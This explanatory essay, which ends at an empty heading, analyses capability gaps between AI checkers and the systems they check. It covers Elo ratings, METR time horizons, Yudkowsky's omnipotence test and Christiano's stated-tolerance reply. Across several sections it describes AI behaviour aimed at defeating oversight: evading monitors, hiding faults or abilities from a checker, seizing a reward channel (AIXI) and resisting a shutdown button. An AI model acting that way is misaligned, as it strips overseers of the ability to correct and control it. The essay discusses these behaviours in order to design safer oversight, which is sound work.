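# Capability gaps between AI systems in normal operation: how large they could grow unnoticed, and whether to design for them

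## What a capability gap is and how it is measured

Many arrangements for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe have one system check the work of another. Suppose a company uses one language model to propose plans for moving a customer database to new servers, and a second to look for faults in each plan before anyone carries it out. This works well for months. Then the company replaces the first model with a newer, better one but keeps the second. The new plans contain fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find, and nobody has tested whether the second model can still find them.

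*Variation in Verification* (2025) measured something close to this by pairing each of 15 checking models with each of 15 answering models. The checkers accepted nearly all correct answers, whichever model wrote them. But the stronger the model that wrote a wrong answer, the less often the checkers caught it. Stronger models also made fewer surface-level slips, so the errors left for the checkers to find were subtler.

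Could one AI system, in ordinary use, get so far ahead of another that the arrangement between them stops working without anyone noticing? Should designers build for gaps that large? These questions came up in comments on *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should stay safe, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about anything. One commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, answered that designing for large gaps between systems is useful only if such gaps are plausible in normal operation.

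Capability is what a system can do on a class of tasks with given tools, instructions and computing budget. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two AI systems, or two parts of one system, that work with or against each other. The checker is the system that judges, monitors or verifies the work of another, called the checked system. An arrangement's tolerance is the largest capability gap at which it still works as intended.

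### Where a gap matters

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) used the term "robustness to relative scale" to describe designs that do not depend on their parts being similarly powerful. His example was a system where one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first becomes more powerful relative to the second, it may find plans that exploit the second's weaknesses. The proposer and the fault-finder can be separate products or parts of the same one.

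Another pair of this kind is used during training, the process that makes a model. A training program repeatedly runs the model on examples, compares its output with what the developers want, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. For many skills, nobody can write down what makes an answer good, so developers collect human judgements of answers and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict them. The model being trained to answer, called the policy, produces many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. If the developers leave the reward model fixed, only the policy improves with each round.

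*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising with further optimization, while the true quality of the answers peaked and then fell. A judge whose errors are random does less damage. In the paper's own simulation, such a judge chose from 4,096 candidates using scores that correlated at only 0.5 with true quality, and it still delivered half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. Training does more damage because it moves a policy towards the particular errors that raise its score.

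A gap can also lie between versions of the same model, as when a developer uses last year's model to monitor this year's. The developer can partly choose the size of this gap, from a single training update, which leaves the model almost unchanged, to the many months of work that can separate public releases. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study chains of such steps, in which a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise stronger systems.

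A capability gap can also exist between systems with different owners, such as a buyer's agent bargaining with a seller's, or a bank's fraud filter facing a thief's model. The 2016 comment mentions both "a world containing many AI systems" and subsystems of a single system. Each owner can test its own system thoroughly and still know little about the other, so a gap that a single company would find in its own test results can go unmeasured when the systems have different owners.

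### Power, normal operation and noticing

The comment is about disparities in power, which is capability together with resources (number of copies, computing budget, permissions and access). Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model as programmers, with the right to change its code, and one copy of the same model to review their work. The capability gap is zero, but the power gap is very large, and the reviewer may miss faults because it cannot read everything. The power gap can also be smaller than the capability gap, if the more capable system has a small computing budget and no network access.

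Both definitions include computing budget, but a test of capability holds it fixed, while power includes whatever budget the system actually gets. Most published tests measure capability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an exception from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's metric, the expenditure horizon, is the amount of money at which an AI agent and human labour buy the same improvement. Below that amount the agent buys more improvement, and above it human labour does. METR tried this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, giving six models up to $10,000 per run, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

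Normal operation means training, testing and use as the developers intend. It includes upgrades, new tools, larger budgets and rewritten instructions, so the company with the database never left normal operation. Theft, sabotage and deliberately extreme tests, including the omnipotence test, fall outside it. The two sides dispute whether a failure on that test is evidence about ordinary use.

A gap is unnoticed if nobody responsible for the system, human or AI, has measured or inferred it in time to act on it. If a company learns in June that its checker stopped catching faults in March, it failed to notice the gap for three months. A company that took no measurements but expected trouble from the upgrade and had an engineer read the plans did notice the gap, even though it could not have said how large it was.

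In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the website's original page for the proposal, the disparities have to go unnoticed "by the AI systems that are designing new AI systems", rather than by people. Such systems could run more tests and read more records than any human team. But someone has to trust them to understand what they find and to report it, and one of them may be the system that has become more capable than the rest. Today's models are also poor at designing tests, which is part of this job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful.

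### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. They turn a record of wins and losses into points, and the difference in points between two players predicts how often each will win. For the weaker side, the chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

When the gap is 0, the power of ten is 1, so p is 1/2, or 50%. When the gap is 100, the power of ten is about 1.78, so p is 1/2.78, or 36%. When the gap is 400, the power of ten is 10, so p is 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten, so at 800 it wins about one game in a hundred. The 400 and the base of ten are chess conventions and have no special meaning for AI.

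To apply this to oversight, Engels and colleagues defined a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to thwart it. They recorded how often each model won as Guard against every model as Houdini and fitted the ratings that best reproduced those results. Each model received a separate rating for each role, because a model that is good at checking may not be good at getting past a checker. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They call this an imperfect proxy, partly because the votes may reflect people's preferences more than a model's intelligence.

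General rating points did not convert to rating points in these games at a constant rate. A higher general rating helped the Guard much more than the Houdini in some games and much less in others. A checker that trails by 400 points on Chatbot Arena may therefore have well above a 9% chance of catching its opponent in one game and a lower chance in another.

An Elo gap also describes only how often one system beats another. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of chess engines, which never lose to people, largely because they make no clear mistakes. Few would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. Likewise, a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, but this does not make it a thousand times better at coding. This limitation matters less for a checker, because what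 counts is whether it catches the fault. It is still a mistake to use a rating from one game to predict results in another.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure compares models with people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

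P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work on its own. The model usually finishes much faster than the person did.

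The length of a horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported horizons roughly five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. A safety check may need 99%, which nobody can yet measure. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. A model that succeeds half the time overall may also fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. If checking works the same way, a checker with a respectable average could still miss some kinds of fault every time.

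Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own paper as stating that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents. This is the most serious omission for measuring gaps between systems. Two models' time horizons show how far each gets alone, but they contain no direct evidence of what happens when one model reviews the other or tries to deceive it.

The tasks were also self-contained and scored automatically, and most came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that real research work is far messier and that its horizons are far shorter.

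The measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) calculated that reasonable changes to the fitted curve could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than either figure alone, because the errors are partly correlated. METR warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it then used. According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

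Even if two models' time horizons were known exactly, the size of the gap between them would depend on how it is expressed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The difference is 426 minutes, which is more than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. As a ratio, the gap is a factor of 2.5, or about 1.3 doublings. The essay finds that each doubling corresponds to solving about 6% more of the test tasks, so the gap can also be expressed as about 8% more tasks solved. Ratios are more sensible for comparing models, though the data don't require this choice.

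### Composite indices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids reliance on a single set of tasks. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the gap between them is 3 units. Epoch AI then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. It explains that only differences between models are meaningful, not the absolute values.

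Those differences depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of this shape. They also depend on which benchmarks exist, and people tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time. A specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field, which could mislead anyone choosing or facing a specialist checker. The index also leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so, like the time horizon, it omits the head-to-head contests that would be most directly relevant to one system checking another.

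### What a single number hides

Points on one of these scales do not convert into points on another. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, but this was a correlation among the models of the time, and a model trained mainly for one kind of work might not follow it. Neither the index nor the time horizon gives the Elo gap in a particular oversight game, which has to be measured by playing that game.

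A single number can capture part of a model's overall capability. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one common dimension accounts for only about half the variation in scores. A second dimension, which is much weaker and only borderline significant, separates out models that are good at agentic tasks, in which they take many steps with software tools, but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of the time clustered at one end of this dimension.

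Two models can therefore have the same index score, and so a measured gap of zero, while one is better at operating software and the other at mathematics. If the first writes a plan with a subtle calculation error, the second may well catch it, but if the second writes the plan, the first may miss the same error.

A single model can also differ in how well it produces answers and how well it checks them. Developers often assume that checking is easier, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work showing that this assumption is fragile when the checker is imperfect, and cites reported cases of models that produce answers better than they check them. In the paper's own experiments with invented facts, models were reliably better at checking only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

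The size of the gap also depends on how each model is used. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training or computing budget to bring out what a model can do. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it before the main test. If a company gives its new planner a good harness but runs its old checker on a short prompt and a small budget, the gap is wider than the published scores suggest. The company can measure that gap directly by planting known faults in the new model's plans, running the checker as it runs in daily use, and counting how many faults it finds.

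## The case for safety at any gap

Planting faults in the new model's plans tests only one planner with one checker, so someone has to remember to repeat the test after the next upgrade. Yudkowsky proposes designing AI systems so that safety does not depend on anyone having measured the gap correctly.

### The omnipotence test

The test is to consider what an AI's program, exactly as written, would do if the AI suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent. If it would cause a disaster, then only the AI's ignorance or weakness prevents one now, and the designers have written a program that would harm them if it could. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why anyone would use computing power that way instead of writing different code.

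Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives AIXI as an example of a design that fails. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward, a number that arrives through an input channel. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the channel and use it to train AIXI. As long as they control it, AIXI gets the most reward by doing what they want. But Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get even more by seizing the channel from them. Its behavior would change because it had new options, while its goal stayed the same.

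Yudkowsky would treat any prediction of this kind as a bug, at least in an AI that acts in the real world. If NASA found that its rocket software would crash and the engines explode whenever four planets lined up, he reasons, the engineers would fix the fault even if the next alignment was a century away. Correct code would not blow up the engines under any alignment, and a crash in one odd case shows that the code handles some more general case wrongly. He argues that a predictable failure under omnipotence likewise exposes a flaw that the design already has.

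Some programmers already work to this standard. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system that puts security first, treat every crash as a security flaw, however exotic its cause. A crash shows that the program can behave in ways they didn't intend, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The same Arbital page quotes the story of donotreply.com, a domain that companies used as a fake return address without owning it. They must have assumed that any replies would be harmless. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company would have needed some cleverness to work out what might arrive there, but it could have avoided the problem simply by refusing to use an address it did not control.

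Designers can make similar assumptions about what an AI cannot do. If programmers plan to watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button when they see one, they are safe only if every gain takes longer than their reaction time. They may have good grounds for believing this, for example if no sharp gain has ever happened within a single day. Yudkowsky still would not rely on it for safety, because it is hard to be extremely confident about the limits of an advanced AI's speed or power. His alternative is for the AI itself to detect any gain the programmers have not approved, and pause until they approve it.

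He applies the same reasoning to planning. Programmers can give an AI a blacklist of features that a plan must not have, or a whitelist of the kinds of plan it may carry out. If the AI becomes able to do thousands of new things that neither list covers, the blacklist permits them all, while the whitelist excludes them until the users add some.

### The non-adversarial principle

The omnipotence test is a special case of a broader rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should build an AI so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. For example, designers who want to keep an AI off the internet should first ask how to build one that would not use the internet even if it had access, and then disconnect it as a second step.

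The argument for safety at any gap treats an AI as a search. Given a task, the AI looks through possible strategies for one that would accomplish it, and saying that it "wants" something is shorthand for what the search is looking for. If an AI has a reason to reach the internet and its designers have only cut off its access, it is searching for a way through and they are betting that it won't find one. One far-fetched way would be to access the computer's memory in a pattern that gives off mobile-phone signals. The designers can block that route and any other they think of, but they cannot be confident that they have thought of them all.

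Computer security has examples of overlooked routes. A program that checks passwords can leak the password even if it only answers yes or no. If it compares letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter. By timing many guesses, an attacker can find the first letter, then the second, and so on. A builder could prove mathematically that the program gives no other answers and still miss this leak. In 2003, researchers demonstrated a more complicated attack of the same type on secure web servers.

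Trained defenders can force human attackers, even government agencies, to use a lot of resources. Arbital argues that people cannot do this against an adversary far more intelligent than themselves, and would have little way of knowing if they had. If so, any measure that relies on outwitting the stronger system works only up to some capability gap. Safety at any gap then requires that the stronger system not be trying to defeat the measure.

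Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* compares three approaches to safety, using the example of an AI that gains internet access. A directed AI uses the access well because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI does not use it because its programmers have not yet approved that domain. Opposition means trying to stop an AI that would misuse the access if it could. Under the omnipotence test, designers must assume that the AI will get access at some unpredictable time, so they may rely on direction and limitation but not on opposition.

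Opposing measures still have a place as a fallback. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells, even though their designers don't intend the core to melt down. Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, advises designers to begin as if no such measures existed, so that the measures don't distract them from working out what kind of AI would not want to harm anyone, however powerful it was. They should then assume that this first line of defence has failed, and add whatever barriers might hold against an AI with realistic powers. If the AI tests the barriers, the designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

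How much a design can rely on a checker therefore depends on what the checker is meant to catch. By Yudkowsky's standard, a checker meant to catch deliberate sabotage should only be a fallback, because it opposes the planner. A checker can catch unintended mistakes without opposing the planner, since the planner is not trying to get them through.

Arbital calls building a non-adversarial AI a major open problem and illustrates the difficulty with a shutdown button. An AI tasked with fetching coffee can't do it once switched off, so a capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also find ways to prevent shutdown. If the programmers also give it the goal of having a shutdown button, it will favor one that nobody presses. If the added goal is that people can press the button when they choose, the AI has a reason to influence their choice. If the added goal is to switch off after a press,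 it has a reason to build a second agent to fetch the coffee anyway. The programmers could try to stop it from thinking about the button, but an accurate model of the world includes the button.

### Gaps between the parts of a system

The thought experiment gives unlimited power to a whole AI. In the comments, Christiano apparently asked whether Yudkowsky also wanted safety if only one subsystem became omniscient, and Yudkowsky said he did. If a system becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have made it detect that A was getting too far ahead and then limit A, suspend itself or otherwise fail safely.

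Yudkowsky asks only that the system do no harm once the gap exceeds its tolerance, not that it keep working at every gap. If A proposes plans and B checks them, the stronger demand would require B to find every fault that an omniscient A could hide, which no real checker could do. The database company could meet Yudkowsky's demand, at least for upgrades, by requiring an engineer to read each plan from a changed planner before it goes ahead. This would slow the company down whenever it upgraded, and it would not improve the checker.

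The original test contains the same allowance. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might be unable to use sudden unlimited power well, or even safely. If so, it should recognise that something strange has happened and suspend itself.

He also asked his critic what mechanism would keep the system safe if A did get far ahead. Another reader pointed out that the critic had called this situation unlikely, not safe.

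### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant divides the same concern into three parts. A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Designers can check this by asking what would happen if the AI fully maximized whatever it is optimizing, which is very close to the omnipotence test. For example, they might restrict an AI so that its best way of doing its task has a side effect they want. A stronger AI may find a way around the restrictions and do the task without the side effect.

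Robustness to scaling down means that the design does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that takes only actions it predicts humans would approve of. If it is weaker than its designers expected, it predicts wrongly. If its method also combines many predicted humans, the errors can compound until it pursues an effectively random goal. The omnipotence test covers only gains in capability, so it cannot reveal this problem.

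Garrabrant's pair of proposer and fault-finder lacks robustness to relative scale. Both parts might be safe at some equal level of capability, but the pair could still fail when one becomes more capable than the other.

Garrabrant expects such differences to arise. He has the impression that AI is very early on a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, so large differences could eventually appear very quickly. The early part of such a curve is nearly exponential. Suppose capability doubles every year and a checker is always one year behind the system it checks. When the checker is at 1, the other system is at 2, and the difference is 1. Three years later they are at 8 and 16, and the difference is 8, but the ratio is still two. Whether the checker's job has become harder depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters for checking, and Garrabrant does not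 address that in his short post.

*Embedded Agency* (2018), a series Demski and Garrabrant wrote for MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, considers a capability gap between two parts of a single mind. An epistemic part tries to form accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part tries to achieve the agent's goals. Because the instrumental part uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing, making the epistemic part believe that all is well looks just as good to it as succeeding. If the instrumental part becomes capable enough relative to the epistemic part, it may choose to fool the epistemic part.

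Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design, since the parts of a real system are unlikely to be separate agents with their own goals. But they think conflicts between parts are hard to avoid, especially when nobody built the parts on purpose. Training searches a huge range of possible programs for one that performs well, and that program may itself contain a search with its own goal. A developer who does not know such a part exists cannot compare its capability with the rest of the system's.

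They also give the more ordinary example of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and a second tries to tell the imitations from the real thing. Each learns from its results against the other. If one gets too strong, the weaker one can no longer learn anything from its results, and training can fail.

Demski and Garrabrant think a proposal that lacks robustness can sometimes be acceptable, but only if its designers have a strong reason to believe that they are at the right scale. They also think designers should not count on outsmarting a system's intelligent parts without a strong account of why they will always be able to.

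Testing can't fully provide that reason. MIRI's example is a search for a program that only ever prints 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before their first 0. Let BB(L) be the longest time that any program of length L takes to print its first 0, leaving out those that never print one. To be completely sure of a program of that length, an observer would have to watch it print BB(L) ones. BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of length L doesn't remove the problem, because there are only exponentially many of them and BB(L) divided by an exponential still grows faster than every such function.

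### Impossible cases and real flaws

A rocket accident offers some support for the view that failure in an impossible case always reveals a flaw that matters in possible ones. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the first Ariane 5, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The rocket's guidance units ran nearly the same software as those of the older Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and one of the unprotected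 variables overflowed.

The engineers had relied on a guess about limits to keep the system safe, and the guess failed when one part of the system changed and another stayed the same. The same thing happened at the database company. However, the value that caused the failure was normal for an Ariane 5 flight. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. To find it, the engineers only had to examine the range of values that the new rocket would reach.

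Some failures under extreme conditions don't indicate a flaw. Every bridge collapses under a heavy enough load, and engineers do not call this a bug. The rocket code in Yudkowsky's analogy is different because programmers could have written code that didn't crash when the planets aligned. An AI's failure under omnipotence is strong evidence of a flaw if it results from what the AI is trying to achieve. AIXI, for example, has the same goal at every level of power and might act on it whenever it sees an opening. But if the failure results from the limits of a finite part, such as a checker that cannot keep up with an omniscient planner, it shows only that there is a limit to what the system can tolerate. Yudkowsky could reply that software, unlike a bridge, can stop itself when the load becomes too great, but then safety depends on how well it detects the load.

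*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives another reason extreme cases can matter: an AI looking for ways to cause harm will search for even a very rare opening. Ten people who check a hostile AI's proposals for traps will probably miss one. But training is not designed to produce a hostile AI. If half the models it might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether any exist. By this reasoning, the Busy Beaver argument shows that testing cannot give certainty, but it is little help in estimating how likely a well-tested system is to fail.

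The same essay explains how a worst-case assumption can be useful even when the worst case is unlikely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption also works in every easier situation. Designers could use the omnipotence test in the same way, without claiming that every design that fails it has a hidden bug. The drawback is that they would reject some designs that would have been safe enough in practice. Arbital says this strictness might waste resources on an ordinary word processor, but defends it for space probes, nuclear reactors and advanced AI, where one failure can be catastrophic.

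### Whether the detector can keep up

Yudkowsky's reply about subsystems requires something that can detect when A has become too much more capable than B. If B does this, the original weakness returns, because an A that can get faults past B may also be able to hide its ability from B. A third system would also have to keep up with A. If A reports on itself, safety depends on A's honesty, which brings back the open problem of the shutdown button.

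A detector can still be a simple program that watches for events that tend to come before a gain, such as a training update, a new tool or a larger computing budget, and stops the system at each one. It can do this however capable A is, provided that A cannot tamper with it. Stopping the system this way doesn't require an estimate of the gap, and neither does a whitelist. But both may fail if A becomes more capable in a way that nobody listed, for example by discovering a new use for a tool it already has. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to resume, which requires knowing how far ahead A is.

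Stopping can itself cause harm. The Ariane 5 guidance unit detected its error, but its specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, a decision that finally proved fatal, according to Lions. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover, but the backup ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the findings, includes "no processor shutdown" on detecting a fault among the corrections. An AI that suspends itself halfway through moving a customer database could also do damage, so its designers have to work out beforehand when it can safely stop.

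Garrabrant calls robustness to scale very difficult to achieve. He accepts that people may have to depend on systems without it and be careful not to push them too far, but asks that they at least realise they are doing so. To be careful in this way, they need some idea of how far is too far, and Yudkowsky hoped to avoid having to measure that.

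## The case for a stated tolerance

Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that designers can often say how large a capability gap their system can tolerate. If a planner and its checker work well together up to a known gap, and ordinary upgrades never create a larger one without someone noticing, the designers would gain little by preparing for an omniscient planner.

### The 2016 objection

The objection appears in the comments on the omnipotence test at Arbital. Surviving copies omit the commenters' names, so the attribution to Christiano is an inference. A later comment calls the objector "Paul", and Christiano (2015) was debating Yudkowsky in comments on the same website about three months before Arbital last updated the test. The reply that begins "Yes!" is presumably Yudkowsky's, because its writer takes responsibility for what the test requires.

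The objector grants that it would be good if a system stayed safe even when one part became omniscient and the others did not, but he thinks this is ambitious. Yudkowsky replies that the system only has to fail safely. This makes the demand more modest but does not answer the rest of the objection.

The objector also doubts that massive disparities in power will arise in normal operation without being obvious to the AI systems that design new AI systems. Those designers can deal with a massive gap if they notice it in time, and the arrangement can tolerate a small gap that they miss. Only a gap that is both unnoticed and too large to tolerate would justify a special design, so the value of that design depends on how likely such gaps are.

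Suppose an unnoticed gap beyond the tolerance would cost a company $100 million. A design that removes the risk completely is worth $100,000 if the chance of such a gap over the system's lifetime is 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if the chance is 1 in 10. Yudkowsky treats any predictable failure as a bug, so his argument doesn't start from a probability. He is also thinking of failures that could kill everyone, and even a very small chance of that would justify an expensive design.

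The objector then considers that Yudkowsky might extend his argument to gaps by asking why we should think the real gap is small enough, if an arrangement fails at a large enough one. He doesn't find this very persuasive, because he thinks designers can work out fairly exactly how small the gap has to be.

Yudkowsky's best point is that it is hard to be sure a single AI is too weak to cause a disaster, because nobody can list everything it might discover. Whether a checker can keep up with a planner is a narrower question. Developers can give the planner more computing time, or the checker less, and see when the checker starts to miss faults. They can then set a limit well below that point, much as engineers give an elevator a maximum load. Many elevators also have a sensor that stops them from moving when they are overloaded, which is the kind of safe failure Yudkowsky wants, but someone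 had to choose the weight that triggers it. His own proposal, to detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead of another, needs a similar number.

But the comment gives no such number and no method for finding one. In the 2015 debate, which was about whether a highly intelligent AI could have any goal at all, Christiano warned against trusting a related kind of rough estimate. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI was 10% as effective as another when the true figure was 0.0001%. He therefore preferred to aim for approaches that lose no efficiency as systems grow, unless this turned out to be impossible. Yudkowsky could similarly argue that a comfortable safety margin may not be enough if an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

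### Growing together

A tolerance for gaps does not limit how capable the whole system may become. In Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, Christiano describes his own test for whether a safety method will last. He asks whether the method would keep working if training succeeded and produced models that scored extremely well on their objective. He believes Yudkowsky basically endorses this way of thinking.

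Both men want safety to survive large gains in capability, but they differ over whether designers may assume that the parts will stay close in capability as they improve. A checker rated 1,000 with a tolerance of 100 Elo points could oversee a planner rated 1,100. With the same tolerance, a checker rated 3,000 could oversee a planner rated 3,100.

This works only if a gap of 100 points is equally dangerous at both levels. One commenter on Garrabrant's post about robustness to scale wrote that in complex systems, properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. Developers who state a tolerance should therefore also state the range of capability in which they tested it, and test again when their systems leave that range.

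Another commenter on the post, apparently Christiano, was ambivalent about whether designs need to be robust to relative scale. He thought developers could often get strong evidence about relative capabilities, and could also have pretty good theoretical reasons. As an extreme example, he said his own scheme probably required only something like the assumption that one more training update doesn't make the model much better.

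### One update at a time

The scheme was Christiano's plan for building capable AI in small steps. Yudkowsky criticised it in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano wanted to start with weak agents that aren't searching for anything harmful, combine them into a system that can do more than any one of them, and then repeat the process. At each step, the overseer would be more capable than the agent it oversaw.

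The overseer would also get some insight into how the weaker agent thinks. For example, the agent could share its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, with a second agent that explains what the first is doing. This matters because some faults don't show in the results. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends out phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else.

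An invented example shows how much small steps could help. Suppose a model gains 0.05 Elo points per training update at getting faults past a checker, which is a saved copy of the same model. A fresh copy has a 50% chance of catching a fault. After one update, the copy is 0.05 points behind and its chance has fallen to 49.993%.

Suppose the developer replaces the checker with a fresh copy every 2,000 updates. Just before each replacement, the gap is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 points, and the Elo formula gives the checker a 36% chance. If the developer instead leaves the checker unchanged for 20,000 updates while the model improves at the same rate, the gap reaches 1,000 points and the chance falls to 0.3%.

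The developer can also start from the lowest acceptable chance of catching a fault, q, and work out the tolerance T in Elo points:

T = 400 × log₁₀((1 − q)/q)

Dividing T by the gain per update gives the longest the developer can wait between replacements. If q is 25%, T is about 191 points, so at 0.05 points per update the developer can wait about 3,800 updates. If a better training method doubles the gain to 0.1 points per update and the schedule stays the same, the gap would grow to about 380 points and the chance would fall to 10%. The developer therefore has to keep measuring both the tolerance and how fast the model improves.

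A 36% chance of detecting each attempt can become a high chance of detecting at least one if the model keeps trying. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. With a 0.3% chance of detecting each one, it would be about 97%. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a checker that misses one kind of fault may miss it every time. Where a single success could do serious harm, a 36% chance of detection is far too low.

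A team of copies might do better. If teamwork added 150 points to the checker's rating, it would be 50 points ahead just before each replacement and have a 57% chance. Yudkowsky doubts that teams gain understanding this way. He imagines agents that each live for one day and start out knowing only basic arithmetic. They might learn algebra by evening, but he doesn't see how any number of them could design something that requires advanced calculus, unless they were following steps they didn't understand. In that case their good intentions wouldn't protect anyone, because none of them could tell what the team as a whole was doing. Christiano agreed that agents with good aims can together carry out a harmful search. He hoped to settle how well people and AIs can divide up thinking by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and then testing them.

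Small errors can also accumulate. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) discussed an AI that predicts its operator's instructions instead of waiting for them. Suppose the operator would give an important instruction in about one round out of 100. In any single round, the best prediction is that the operator won't give it. But if the AI predicts this in all 100 rounds, it never receives the instruction, and the result could be catastrophic.

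Yudkowsky suspected that one of his core disagreements with Christiano was that Christiano felt less strongly that enough minor-seeming problems add up to certain death, though he allowed that he might be misrepresenting Christiano. He compared making a smarter-than-human AI to building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy. In the refreshed-checker example, the capability gap cannot accumulate because each replacement resets it to zero. But a blind spot that each copy inherits from the last could survive every replacement.

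### When one side improves faster

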